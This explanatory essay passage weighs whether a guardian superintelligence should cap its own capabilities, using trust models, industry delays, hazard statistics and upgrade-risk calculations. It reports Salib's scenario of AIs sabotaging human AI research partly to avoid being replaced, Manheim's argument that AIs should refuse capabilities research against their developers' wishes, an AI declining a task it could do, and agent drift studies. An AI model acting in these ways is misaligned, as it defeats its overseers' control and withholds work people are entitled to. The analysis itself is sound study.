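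How much two AIs need to trust each other depends on the payoffs. Suppose, with invented values, that each gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both improve. If only one improves, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. The one that improves gets less than 10 because its successor may turn on it. If an AI thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from improving. It should hold back if *p* is above one half.

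Mutual restraint is harder to sustain among more AIs. Suppose one defector is enough to spoil the agreement, and each AI holds back with an independent probability of 90%. An AI in a group of seven can then be 53% sure that the other six will all hold back. In a group of eight, this falls to 48%, which is low enough that every AI should race, given these stakes.

Salib gives three reasons why AIs might manage such trust better than people do:

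- They might show one another their code, and so reveal what they plan to do. Salib adds that this requires each AI to understand the relevant parts of the others' code, which may be hard.
- An AI could partly predict another that was an exact copy of itself.
- At first there would be very few AIs able to improve themselves, compared with probably several dozen human-run laboratories capable of breakthroughs in AI.

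The agreement could still fail if people kept building new AIs, because they might create a dangerous superintelligence themselves or add so many participants that cooperation broke down. Salib therefore considers whether the AIs might stop people as well, by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or producing false results that led research into dead ends. The AIs would have another motive to do this, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. If the AIs succeeded, they would have imposed the same ban that a capped guardian needs, but nobody would have chosen them for that role or checked that they wanted to protect humanity.

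David Manheim makes a more direct appeal to AI systems in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay written largely for near-future AIs. Manheim argues that AIs that help build stronger AI are creating their replacements rather than really improving themselves. Their company will try to change the replacements' goals to suit itself, and will probably discard the old models. Manheim argues that even an AI that does not care about people should hesitate, because control that humans lose might not pass to any AI. It might instead be lost to a competition that is almost as bad for AI systems as for humanity. Manheim concludes that such systems should refuse any research that does not clearly favour safety, even if others do not refuse.

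Manheim accepts that this may not work, since companies can retrain or punish a model that refuses. One commenter replied that AIs would face the same pressures as people. Each might reason that if it refused to build its successor, another company's AI would build one anyway. Training would also favour AIs that believed whatever made them productive, such as that their current methods were good enough to align a successor. Another commenter answered that people race partly because they are unsure whether the danger is real, and that more capable AIs should be less unsure. That helps only if the AIs judge the danger before they build the system.

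The commenters also mention tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one, the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves because they did not expect to be able to control the resulting superintelligences. In another, an American AI refused to do capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. Because humans played the AIs, the exercises show only that this strategy occurs to people who think about an AI's position. The second also suggests that AIs might restrain themselves while acting aggressively towards rivals.

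A further objection is that the safest AI might not need to stop improving itself. One commenter guesses that the first AI able to do research as well as the best humans would find ways to improve while keeping its values acceptably intact, perhaps by choosing its own training material. If it started a few months ahead, its lead might grow until it could take over. If other AIs were real contenders, it could propose a pact that allowed only careful self-improvement. If this is right, a group of guardians should agree on how to upgrade, and a guardian that insisted on stopping altogether might be left behind. But the guess assumes that such a system could keep its values through an upgrade fairly easily, and a guardian with a reason to cap itself doubts this.

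### Followers and delays in today's AI industry

Leaders in the AI industry cannot stop others from following, and the best open-weight models are months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its developer released its weights 29 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gaps may be larger, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

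If the leaders had stopped at their public models and the followers had kept their pace, the leaders would have lost their advantage in about three months. A guardian that capped itself without restraining anyone else would also lose its lead if the followers kept their pace, and how long that took would depend on the size of its lead at the start. It could not count on the followers slowing down once they had no one to copy, because they would already know that a system at its level was possible.

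Delays by a single company also achieve little if its research continues. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training for its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns. Using a model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

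Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. These forecasts depend on one model of AI progress, and Lifland describes the estimates for waiting periods as highly uncertain.

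Unlike a singleton, an AI company cannot order the others to stop. Axios describes AI executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race by themselves and are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Governments have the same problem with one another. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Pachocki proposed common limits that, as Kaplan explains, each company would adopt individually, so a company that kept to them would still have to trust its competitors to do the same.

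The small delays in these forecasts are therefore poor evidence against a cap by a guardian that can enforce a ban on everyone, but better evidence about a guardian that is losing control or never had it. Lifland recommends that the United States, which is in that position, pause AI research and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seems determined to race regardless, the United States should resume, but as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. A guardian with a strong rival could similarly grow only as fast as it must to stay ahead, but it would then no longer control when it takes its next upgrade.

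### Alien civilisations

A guardian with perfect control of Earth and all its settlements could still meet an alien civilisation. It could not have monitored or stopped the aliens' AI projects, which might have been running for millions of years before the guardian existed. *AGI and Lock-in* treats alien civilisations as the main exception to its argument that a dominant institution could resist every opponent, because they could already be at least as powerful as the institution at first contact.

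The outcome of meeting another civilisation would depend partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. If nobody could threaten occupied territory, a weaker guardian could keep what it had. It might then benefit from settling widely before it met anyone, which depends more on resources and copies than on a better core. If invasion or destruction were possible, Finnveden and colleagues think the outcome is hard to predict. A guardian that had stopped far below the limits of technology would be at a serious disadvantage against a civilisation that had reached them.

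A guardian probably wouldn't meet aliens for billions of years. Finnveden and colleagues take this estimate from a 2022 analysis by Cook, whose result holds even on assumptions favourable to the existence of aliens. The estimate comes from models of how often civilisations arise and how they spread, and nobody has observed an alien civilisation to check them against. If it is roughly right, aliens give a guardian almost no reason to hurry. A million-year cap would take up only a thousandth of the first billion years, and the guardian could grow during the rest.

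In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space should leave only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled all of them by then would never meet an outsider again. Until then, a guardian with a permanent cap would remain exposed to a rival whose growth it could not limit.

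## Unforeseen hazards and a changing world

A capped guardian knows to look for rival AI, but it may also face dangers it does not know exist. It can handle some hazards, such as an asteroid it has tracked for decades. It understands others but can't stop them, such as a plague whose genome it has sequenced but which it cannot treat. There may also be hazards it cannot conceive of at its present level of capability, just as nobody in 1800 could have conceived of radioactive fallout.

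If the guardian understands the plague, it can estimate how likely an outbreak is and how much a better version of itself would help, then compare that benefit with successor risk. It can also work around its weakness, for instance by closing the laboratories that could make the plague. It can do none of this for an unknown hazard, because its estimates leave that hazard out.

### What a safe record shows

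Fifty safe years are weak evidence that the risk is low, and they support only a weak forecast of the next fifty. If a guardian knows nothing else about the risk and starts by treating every yearly chance of catastrophe from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* safe years the chance of *m* more is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

The chance of another fifty safe years is therefore 51/101, or about one half. A guardian would probably start from a more hopeful assumption, since humanity survived long before it had a guardian. But then most of the guardian's confidence would come from that assumption and little from the fifty years. The record also covers only the conditions of those years, so it is weak evidence about a world with a new technology.

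Small surprises are better evidence about unforeseen hazards than the absence of a disaster. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a guardian has dealt with 2,000 threats, and 40 of them were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next threat will be of a new kind is about 2%. The method doesn't estimate how deadly the new kind would be, and it counts only the threats that the guardian noticed.

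### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones do some harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

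The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
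- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such an event can be less severe than the existential catastrophes a guardian exists to prevent. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

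In one example, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Once the secret spread, a few people would use it to destroy cities, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world. A guardian would make this much less dangerous, because it could watch for anyone building a bomb and stop states from using such weapons on one another. Bostrom argues that highly effective policing and global governance together would make most such technologies survivable and allow research to continue safely. A guardian that provided both would therefore have less reason to fear new inventions.

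A guardian can police dangerous activity only if it recognises the danger. In Bostrom's example of a surveillance system, AI examines video from everyone's wearable cameras and flags suspicious activity. If the guardian did not know that glass, metal and a battery could make a bomb, it would have no reason to flag someone who put them together.

Policing also can't prevent an accident that everyone, including the guardian, believes to be impossible. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom remarks that we may count ourselves lucky that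 the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

A guardian should therefore allow for mistakes in its own calculations. The chance of disaster from an experiment is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster | sound) *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster | flawed) *P*(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the calculation. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations is flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when it is. The true risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. A more capable guardian would probably make fewer mistakes, but it might also try stranger experiments.

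### Whether halting research stops the draws

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with a crowd of people reaching in for money and fame. If a guardian stopped only its own research, these people would keep drawing, and the guardian would no longer examine what they pull out.

Stopping everyone's research would prevent most draws, but Bostrom counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies, so nearly all inventive activity would have to end. He considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. A guardian would make it more realistic but no less harmful. A ban on a single subject is easier but may draw attention to it. In the Szilard example, if the government barred physicists from their field, they would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Even a complete ban would leave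 natural hazards and any hidden flaws in the technology people already use.

Bostrom favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy known as differential technological development. To follow it, a guardian needs clues about whether a technology will be dangerous or protective before anyone invents it. Sometimes these are obvious. For example, an easier way to enrich uranium would clearly help people make bombs. In an unfamiliar field, a more capable guardian might notice clues that the present one would miss.

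A capped guardian could also do research in sealed laboratories before allowing anyone else to, as long as the research did not make it more capable. It would then see new inventions first and could suppress the bad ones. This would not protect anyone from an experiment that destroyed the world the first time the guardian ran it.

### HAWK's hidden weakness

Greater capability can reveal a hazard that was there all along, as a recent case in cryptography shows. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. It was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found a much better attack in about 60 hours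 for roughly $100,000. The model worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but nobody knew whether this was feasible until Claude found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the symmetry cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so the weakness did no harm.

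The two years of review were good evidence that HAWK could resist attackers like its reviewers, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of attacker. A guardian's safe record has the same limitation. However, cryptographers could conceive of this danger, since they already knew that such a symmetry would allow an attack. HAWK is therefore evidence that more capable systems can find hidden flaws, but not that there are dangers people cannot imagine.

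In the same project, Anthropic asked Claude to improve the known attacks on AES, a widely used cipher. Claude at first declined, saying that no improvement was possible. After a researcher urged it to look for new ideas, it made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. The full cipher remains secure. Claude already had the ability to find the improvement but did not use it until the researcher pushed. A guardian with frozen capabilities might likewise find some hazards without an upgrade, by returning to questions it had dismissed.

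Two researchers also took nearly a month to check the AES result, although Claude had found the main idea in a week. A guardian that used a more capable tool to search for hazards might be unable to tell a real warning from a false one.

### Hazards that capability creates

The attack on HAWK showed the designers that their scheme was weak, but it could just as easily have helped a criminal forge signatures. Cortese (2014) argues more generally, in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, that superintelligence is both the greatest source of existential risk and the most promising means of reducing it, because the ability to devise new defences is also the ability to devise new weapons, including some that less intelligent minds could not conceive of. A guardian might never want to use such weapons, but someone could steal its designs, or a successor with different goals could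 inherit them.

Whether more capability helps depends partly on whether a hazard is easier to cause or to foresee. Suppose, as a simplification, that capability has a single scale. Let *c* be the level needed to cause a certain hazard, *f* the level needed to foresee it, and *L* the level of the most capable system in the world. Someone could then cause the hazard without anyone seeing it coming if

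*c* ≤ *L* < *f*.

A natural hazard takes no capability to cause, so *c* is zero. Castle Bravo meets the condition because its designers could build the bomb before they could predict what it would do. If *L* rises, the world's most capable system can foresee more of the existing hazards, but it also becomes possible to cause some hazards that nobody could cause before. Raising *L* makes people safer only if the hazards it reveals are worse than the hidden ones it adds, and nobody knows which are worse.

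This comparison gives some support to a cap that covers the whole world. If nobody can exceed the guardian's level, nobody can cause the hazards that require a more capable mind. A cap on the guardian alone lacks this advantage, because *L* would keep rising as other people's AI improved. Neither kind of cap reveals the natural hazards that the guardian has missed.

Cortese proposes that before each upgrade, an AI should raise human intelligence to the level it is about to reach, so that nobody is ever superintelligent relative to anyone else. People might then be able to check each upgrade properly. But everyone would also become more able to invent technologies that could destroy civilization, and a few people would want to use them.

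### How a frozen guardian can drift

A guardian that never changes its own design may still change what it pursues. In the discussion that Althaus started, jimrandomh traced this kind of drift to changes in the world and in the definitions the AI uses to interpret it. Suppose a guardian's goal is to prevent the deaths of human beings, and after a century some people make digital copies of their minds. If the guardian counts the copies as human beings, it will treat switching one off as a killing. If it doesn't, it may allow someone to delete millions of them. The wording of its goal hasn't changed, but its behaviour now depends on a question its designers never considered.

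Learning can also change a system's values. *AGI and Lock-in* explains that the error correction that protects a stored goal does not prevent changes that come from correctly processing new information. If a guardian's goals sit in a separate part of its design, learning may not change them. But its values might instead be like human values, which seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought and can shift with experience.

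AI agents' behaviour already drifts without any change to their trained weights. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes how an agent's earlier outputs stay in its memory and influence what it does next, so small changes can build on one another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on tasks where their instructions conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily broke instructions that opposed their strongly held values, but resisted pressure to give up those values. Violations tended to become more common as the agents accumulated context, so a check at the start would have missed some of them. Although the study did little to establish the causes, and these agents are far less capable than a guardian, it is good evidence that a system's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed.

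Drift can be hard to tell from sensible adaptation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts a system that changes its priorities because of new intelligence with one that pursues a wrong interpretation of its orders, and reports that testers have no general criterion for telling them apart. If a guardian began to treat digital copies as people, its overseers would have the same difficulty.

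### Selection among a guardian's own parts

A more pessimistic argument concerns the machinery that keeps a guardian running. *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents the theory of that name, which holds that any self-sufficient system of machines will gradually evolve towards expanding itself, until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, by Will Petillo, summarises the argument without endorsing it. Its main steps are:

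1. No system can completely sense, predict and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, replaces or copies itself will therefore change in ways that even a superintelligence cannot foresee.
3. Some of the changed parts will promote their own growth, and natural selection will favour them over parts that serve the system's original goals.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
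5. Machines need conditions that kill living things, such as the heat and chemicals used to make chips, and machines would win the competition.

If the argument is right, a capability cap cannot save the guardian, because it would still have to repair itself. A cap might delay the outcome, since greater intelligence is supposed to require more complex machinery, which would produce more unforeseen changes. But the theory's conclusion is that nobody should build such a system.

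Commenters on Petillo's summary agreed that the fourth step is the crux. One objected that everything possible happens in infinite time, but that this would happen on a timescale that matters only if the superintelligence were incompetent, failing to watch for such changes and correct them. Petillo answered that the claim is about a task no system could perform, however well it used its resources. Another commenter accepted that some error is nearly inevitable, but saw no reason small errors must build up until the system fails, since people already run some systems with very low failure rates.

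Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one part in a million has a change that makes it multiply 1% faster than the others in each round of replacement. If nothing interferes, such parts will make up half the machinery after about 1,390 rounds. If the guardian finds and removes 2% of them in each round, they will die out. So the guardian doesn't need perfect control, as long as it removes harmful parts faster than they spread. The theory's supporters have to show that some parts would always escape, as some cancer cells escape the immune system.

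The guardian could also try to prevent selection from starting. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that warnings about AI evolution have so far been largely abstract. It explains that selection requires variation, heredity and differences in how successfully variants spread. The guardian could use error correction to make copying mistakes extremely rare, build every replacement part from a master design so that changes are not inherited, and decide for itself how many of each part to make. Its parts would still have different experiences, which might change their behavior, but it could reset them before those changes spread.

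Selection may be a greater danger for a guardian that keeps upgrading. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that an advanced AI could, in a single generation, design a descendant that has little in common with it. A guardian that bans new designs removes this source of variation.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI has no reason to become selfish, because people select it for being useful to them. That is reassuring about products that people choose, but less so about a guardian that has maintained itself for centuries. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), behaviour that benefits humans puts AI systems at a competitive disadvantage, and it survives only if they gain some advantage in return. A guardian could provide that advantage by copying only the parts that pass loyalty tests, but this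 would favour any part that was good at passing them, whether or not it was loyal.

### Keeping a frozen guardian's goals in place

*AGI and Lock-in* sets out several remedies for drift, ranging from mild to extreme. The basic one is to keep an unused copy of the original system. When the guardian meets a new situation or has to make a very important decision, it can start this copy, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask it what to do. Because the guardian's explanation may affect the answer, it can start several copies and give each one the evidence in a different order. If the order changes their answers, something other than the guardian's original goals is affecting the decision. An original copy can also review an accurate summary of the experienced guardian's plan and object if the plan breaks a rule that was never meant to be broken.

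Systems that do routine work can frequently return to a tested state. For work that takes long experience, such as research, less experienced copies can supervise the research system and approve each new design. They can also monitor parts of its internal computations for a change of goals without learning the argument that caused the change, which might change their own goals. Majority votes among many systems can cancel out random drift, but not drift that affects them all the same way.

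These methods make it harder for a guardian to cope with change. A five-hundred-year-old original copy has no concept of digital minds, and learning about them might shift its values as it shifted the guardian's. It also lacks experience that might help it recognise a new hazard. And if the original goal never settled whether digital minds are people, several copies may agree on an answer the designers would not have wanted.

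If an argument or piece of information keeps causing trouble, a cautious institution could train simple AIs to recognise it and keep it away from its other AIs. When it had to decide without that information, it could choose an option that was not the best but was certainly not catastrophic. It could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry, by itself or anyone else, that might change its values. The most extreme remedy is to stop technological progress and social change altogether, so that no dilemma arises that the original values can't settle.

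Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate drift from within, though they acknowledge having no argument that rules out every source. They also hope that few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions.

Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution that stops technological progress too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. That is at least a billion years away, so a halt of a few thousand years would add very little to this danger. A permanent halt would be fatal unless the guardian had already learned to settle other solar systems. The guardian could develop space travel before stopping, but it might still stop before it understood some other danger. Humans have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred of its 13 billion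 years, and Finnveden and colleagues are not confident about what will happen in the next trillion years. A guardian that had also halted philosophy would struggle to correct a premature stop, because it would have forbidden the inquiry that might persuade it to start again.

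## The risk of freezing and the risk of upgrading in numbers

A simple model shows how the risk of freezing a guardian compares with the risk of upgrading it. Its numbers are invented, but it shows which quantities matter most.

### One upgrade or none

Suppose a guardian that stays as it is faces a hazard *h* per century, which is the rate at which existential catastrophes get past it. An upgraded guardian would face a lower hazard *h*′. The upgrade fails with probability *p*, which is the successor risk, and humanity does not survive a failure. Humanity's chance of surviving for *T* centuries is then

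e^(−*hT*) if the guardian stays as it is, and

(1 − *p*) e^(−*h*′*T*) if it upgrades now.

The guardian should upgrade if the second chance is higher, which is true when

*p* < 1 − e^(−(*h* − *h*′)*T*).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. If *h* is 0.1% and *h*′ is 0.01%, it depends on *T* as follows:

| Centuries | Survival if the guardian stays as it is | Survival after a successful upgrade | Break-even *p* |
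|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90.5% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 99.99% |

An upgrade with a 5% chance of failure therefore lowers humanity's chance of survival over ten centuries but raises it over a hundred centuries. Over a million years, even an upgrade with a 99% chance of failure raises the chance of survival, from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 270. No sensible guardian would accept such an upgrade today, because it could upgrade later instead of staying frozen for a million years.

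### When the hazard grows

The hazard may rise while the guardian stays the same, for example because rivals improve. Suppose *h* starts at 0.1% per century and grows smoothly, doubling every century. The total hazard over *T* centuries is then 0.001 × (2^*T* − 1)/ln 2, which is about 1.48 for ten centuries. A frozen guardian's chance of keeping humanity alive for that long is about 23%, compared with 99% if the hazard stayed constant. Over twelve centuries, the chance is 0.3%.

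If an upgrade succeeded and cut this growing hazard to a tenth, humanity would have an 86% chance of surviving the ten centuries. The break-even risk would be about 74%, compared with 0.9% when the hazards are constant. But a hazard that doubles every century grows tenfold in 3.3 centuries, after which the guardian would be in as much danger as before and would need another upgrade.

Economists have studied a similar question about technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. If risky technology already exists, further progress can lower the total risk by bringing forward solutions and making people rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the safest growth rate is typically above zero. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they also argue that faster progress shortens the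 time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology. They allow for exceptions when policy fails badly or when acceleration adds risk directly. A guardian's upgrades may fall under the second exception, since each one carries successor risk.

Stagnation might also be safer than these models imply. A commenter discussing *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* guessed that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard would first drop to near zero instead of staying constant. This is plausible if most of the danger comes from new inventions, but less so if it comes from weapons that already exist. Either way, the guess would not apply to a guardian that froze only its own capabilities.

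### Many upgrades in a row

If a guardian makes *n* upgrades and each fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a hundred upgrades with a 1% risk each, that chance is 37%. But the guardian might learn from each upgrade how to make the next one safer. If the first upgrade has a 1% risk and the risk halves each time, the chance that all succeed is about 98%, however many follow, because the risks (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) never add up to more than 2%.

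An endless series of independent upgrades has some chance of never failing only if the risks have a finite sum and no upgrade is certain to fail. Even risks that shrink towards zero can be too large. If the risk of the *k*th upgrade is 1%/*k*, for example, the sum grows without limit, so an upgrade will eventually fail. But the chance of avoiding failure falls very slowly. A million such upgrades have an 87% chance of all succeeding, and it would take about 10^30 to bring that chance down to one half. A guardian that expects to make a few hundred upgrades can therefore tolerate slower learning than one that expects to go on for ever.

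The same condition applies to the hazard between upgrades. A constant *h* adds up without limit, so a frozen guardian will eventually fail. At 0.1% per century, humanity's chance of survival falls to one half after about 69,000 years. A single upgrade that lowers the hazard to a constant *h*′ of 0.01% only postpones that point to about 690,000 years. If the guardian upgraded once a century, and each upgrade halved both the hazard and the risk of the next upgrade, humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely.

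A frozen guardian could also meet the condition if its hazard kept falling. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competition between AI developers, step risk stops during a pause, while state risk continues but falls as safety research goes on. If a guardian's hazard started at 0.1% per century, and its study of itself and the world cut that rate by 10% every century, the total hazard over all future time would be about 0.95%, and humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving without any upgrade. So a permanent cap does not have to end in disaster, but the guardian must keep finding ways to reduce danger without becoming more capable, and it may run out of them.

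### How long to study an upgrade first

A guardian can also use the time before an upgrade to make it safer. Let *p*(*t*) be the risk if the guardian upgrades after *t* centuries of study. Humanity's chance of surviving for *T* centuries is then

e^(−*ht*) (1 − *p*(*t*)) e^(−*h*′(*T* − *t*)).

Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to *t* shows that this chance rises with further waiting as long as

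−*p*′(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)) > *h* − *h*′.

The left-hand side is how fast study improves the odds of a successful upgrade. The right-hand side is the extra hazard humanity faces because the guardian has not upgraded yet. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, covers the same trade-off for the first launch of superintelligence.

Suppose *p* is 5% today and halves with each century of study, while *h* and *h*′ are constant at 0.1% and 0.01%. The first century of waiting lowers *p* by 2.5 percentage points and costs only about 0.09 points of extra hazard. Later centuries gain less, and the best moment to upgrade comes after about 5.3 centuries, when *p* is near 0.13%. Over a hundred centuries, the options compare as follows:

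| When the guardian upgrades | Risk of the upgrade | Survival over 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 94.1% |
| After 3 centuries | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| After 5.3 centuries | 0.13% | 98.4% |
| After 10 centuries | 0.005% | 98.1% |
| Never | None | 90.5% |

Waiting nearly five centuries too long adds no more risk than upgrading two centuries too early. A guardian unsure of the best date should therefore lean towards waiting, as long as the hazard is not rising. If *h* doubles every century and an upgrade would bring it down to a constant 0.01%, the best time to upgrade is after about 2.6 centuries, at a risk of about 0.8%.

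This calculation assumes that study keeps lowering the risk. If study could never bring the risk below 1%, the guardian should still study for about five centuries, but the upgrade would be worthwhile only if humanity's future lasted at least 13 centuries after that. If study did not lower the risk at all, waiting would achieve nothing, and the guardian would have to choose between upgrading now and never upgrading.

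The economist Li Gan builds a more detailed model of this kind for AI companies. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the rate of catastrophe as

(*a* + *bv*) e^(−*S*),

where *a* is the hazard from operating the current system, *b* the hazard per unit of capability gained, *v* the speed at which capability grows, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. Halving the speed doubles the state risk, because the company spends twice as long at each level of capability, but it leaves the step risk unchanged. For a guardian, this means that a rate limit provides protection only if the guardian uses the extra time to learn. Growing slowly is not safer in itself.

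In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a one-year pause for safety research at the start reduces this to 40%. The pause adds very little danger because the early systems are weak. Both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit them, so the scenario is not evidence that a pause would work this well. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. If the research were half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, Gan's formula would give a risk of about 57% with the pause.

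Gan also considers a company that must keep its risk below a ceiling without falling too far behind a rival. To do both, it must gain a certain amount of safety knowledge by a deadline, which no policy can achieve if research is too unproductive. A guardian may face the same problem. Cutting an upgrade's risk from 5% to 0.13% takes about 5.3 halvings, so a guardian that a rival will overtake in three centuries must halve the risk every 57 years. If it manages only one halving per century, it will have to upgrade at a risk of about 0.6% or be overtaken. Putting more resources into research may not help much. In Gan's scenario, devoting twenty times as large a share of computing power to safety research speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.7.

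### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and heart surgery comes from a paper with its own timing models. They ask when humanity should launch its first superintelligence, and they take a "person-affecting" stance, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. In the simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, and so could expect another 1,400 years. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises life expectancy if

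(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. In reply to a commenter, Bostrom said that this is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise.

A second model lets people wait while launching becomes safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk of a failed launch declines. Someone who is alive today can expect to live for

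(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁

more years if the launch happens at time *t*. The first term counts the years before the launch and the second the years after it. Rearranging Bostrom's solution shows that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. Some of the waiting times that Bostrom gives are:

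| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Long waits make sense in this model only when the starting risk is very high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls quickly, the system is soon safe enough, and if it hardly falls, people die while waiting and gain little safety.

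Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. A person who discounts future years by 3% a year should wait longer, because the centuries of extra life lose most of their value. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, this discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. A person who is averse to gambling with their life should also wait somewhat longer. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, people should launch sooner.

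In another version, safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can study it and use its help. The most useful time to pause is then just before full deployment, often for a few months or years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A further version adds safety tests, and people decide whether to launch or wait based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. The paper does not recommend any particular policy, and it lists many ways a real pause could backfire, such as by driving research underground or becoming permanent.

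### Objections to Bostrom's model

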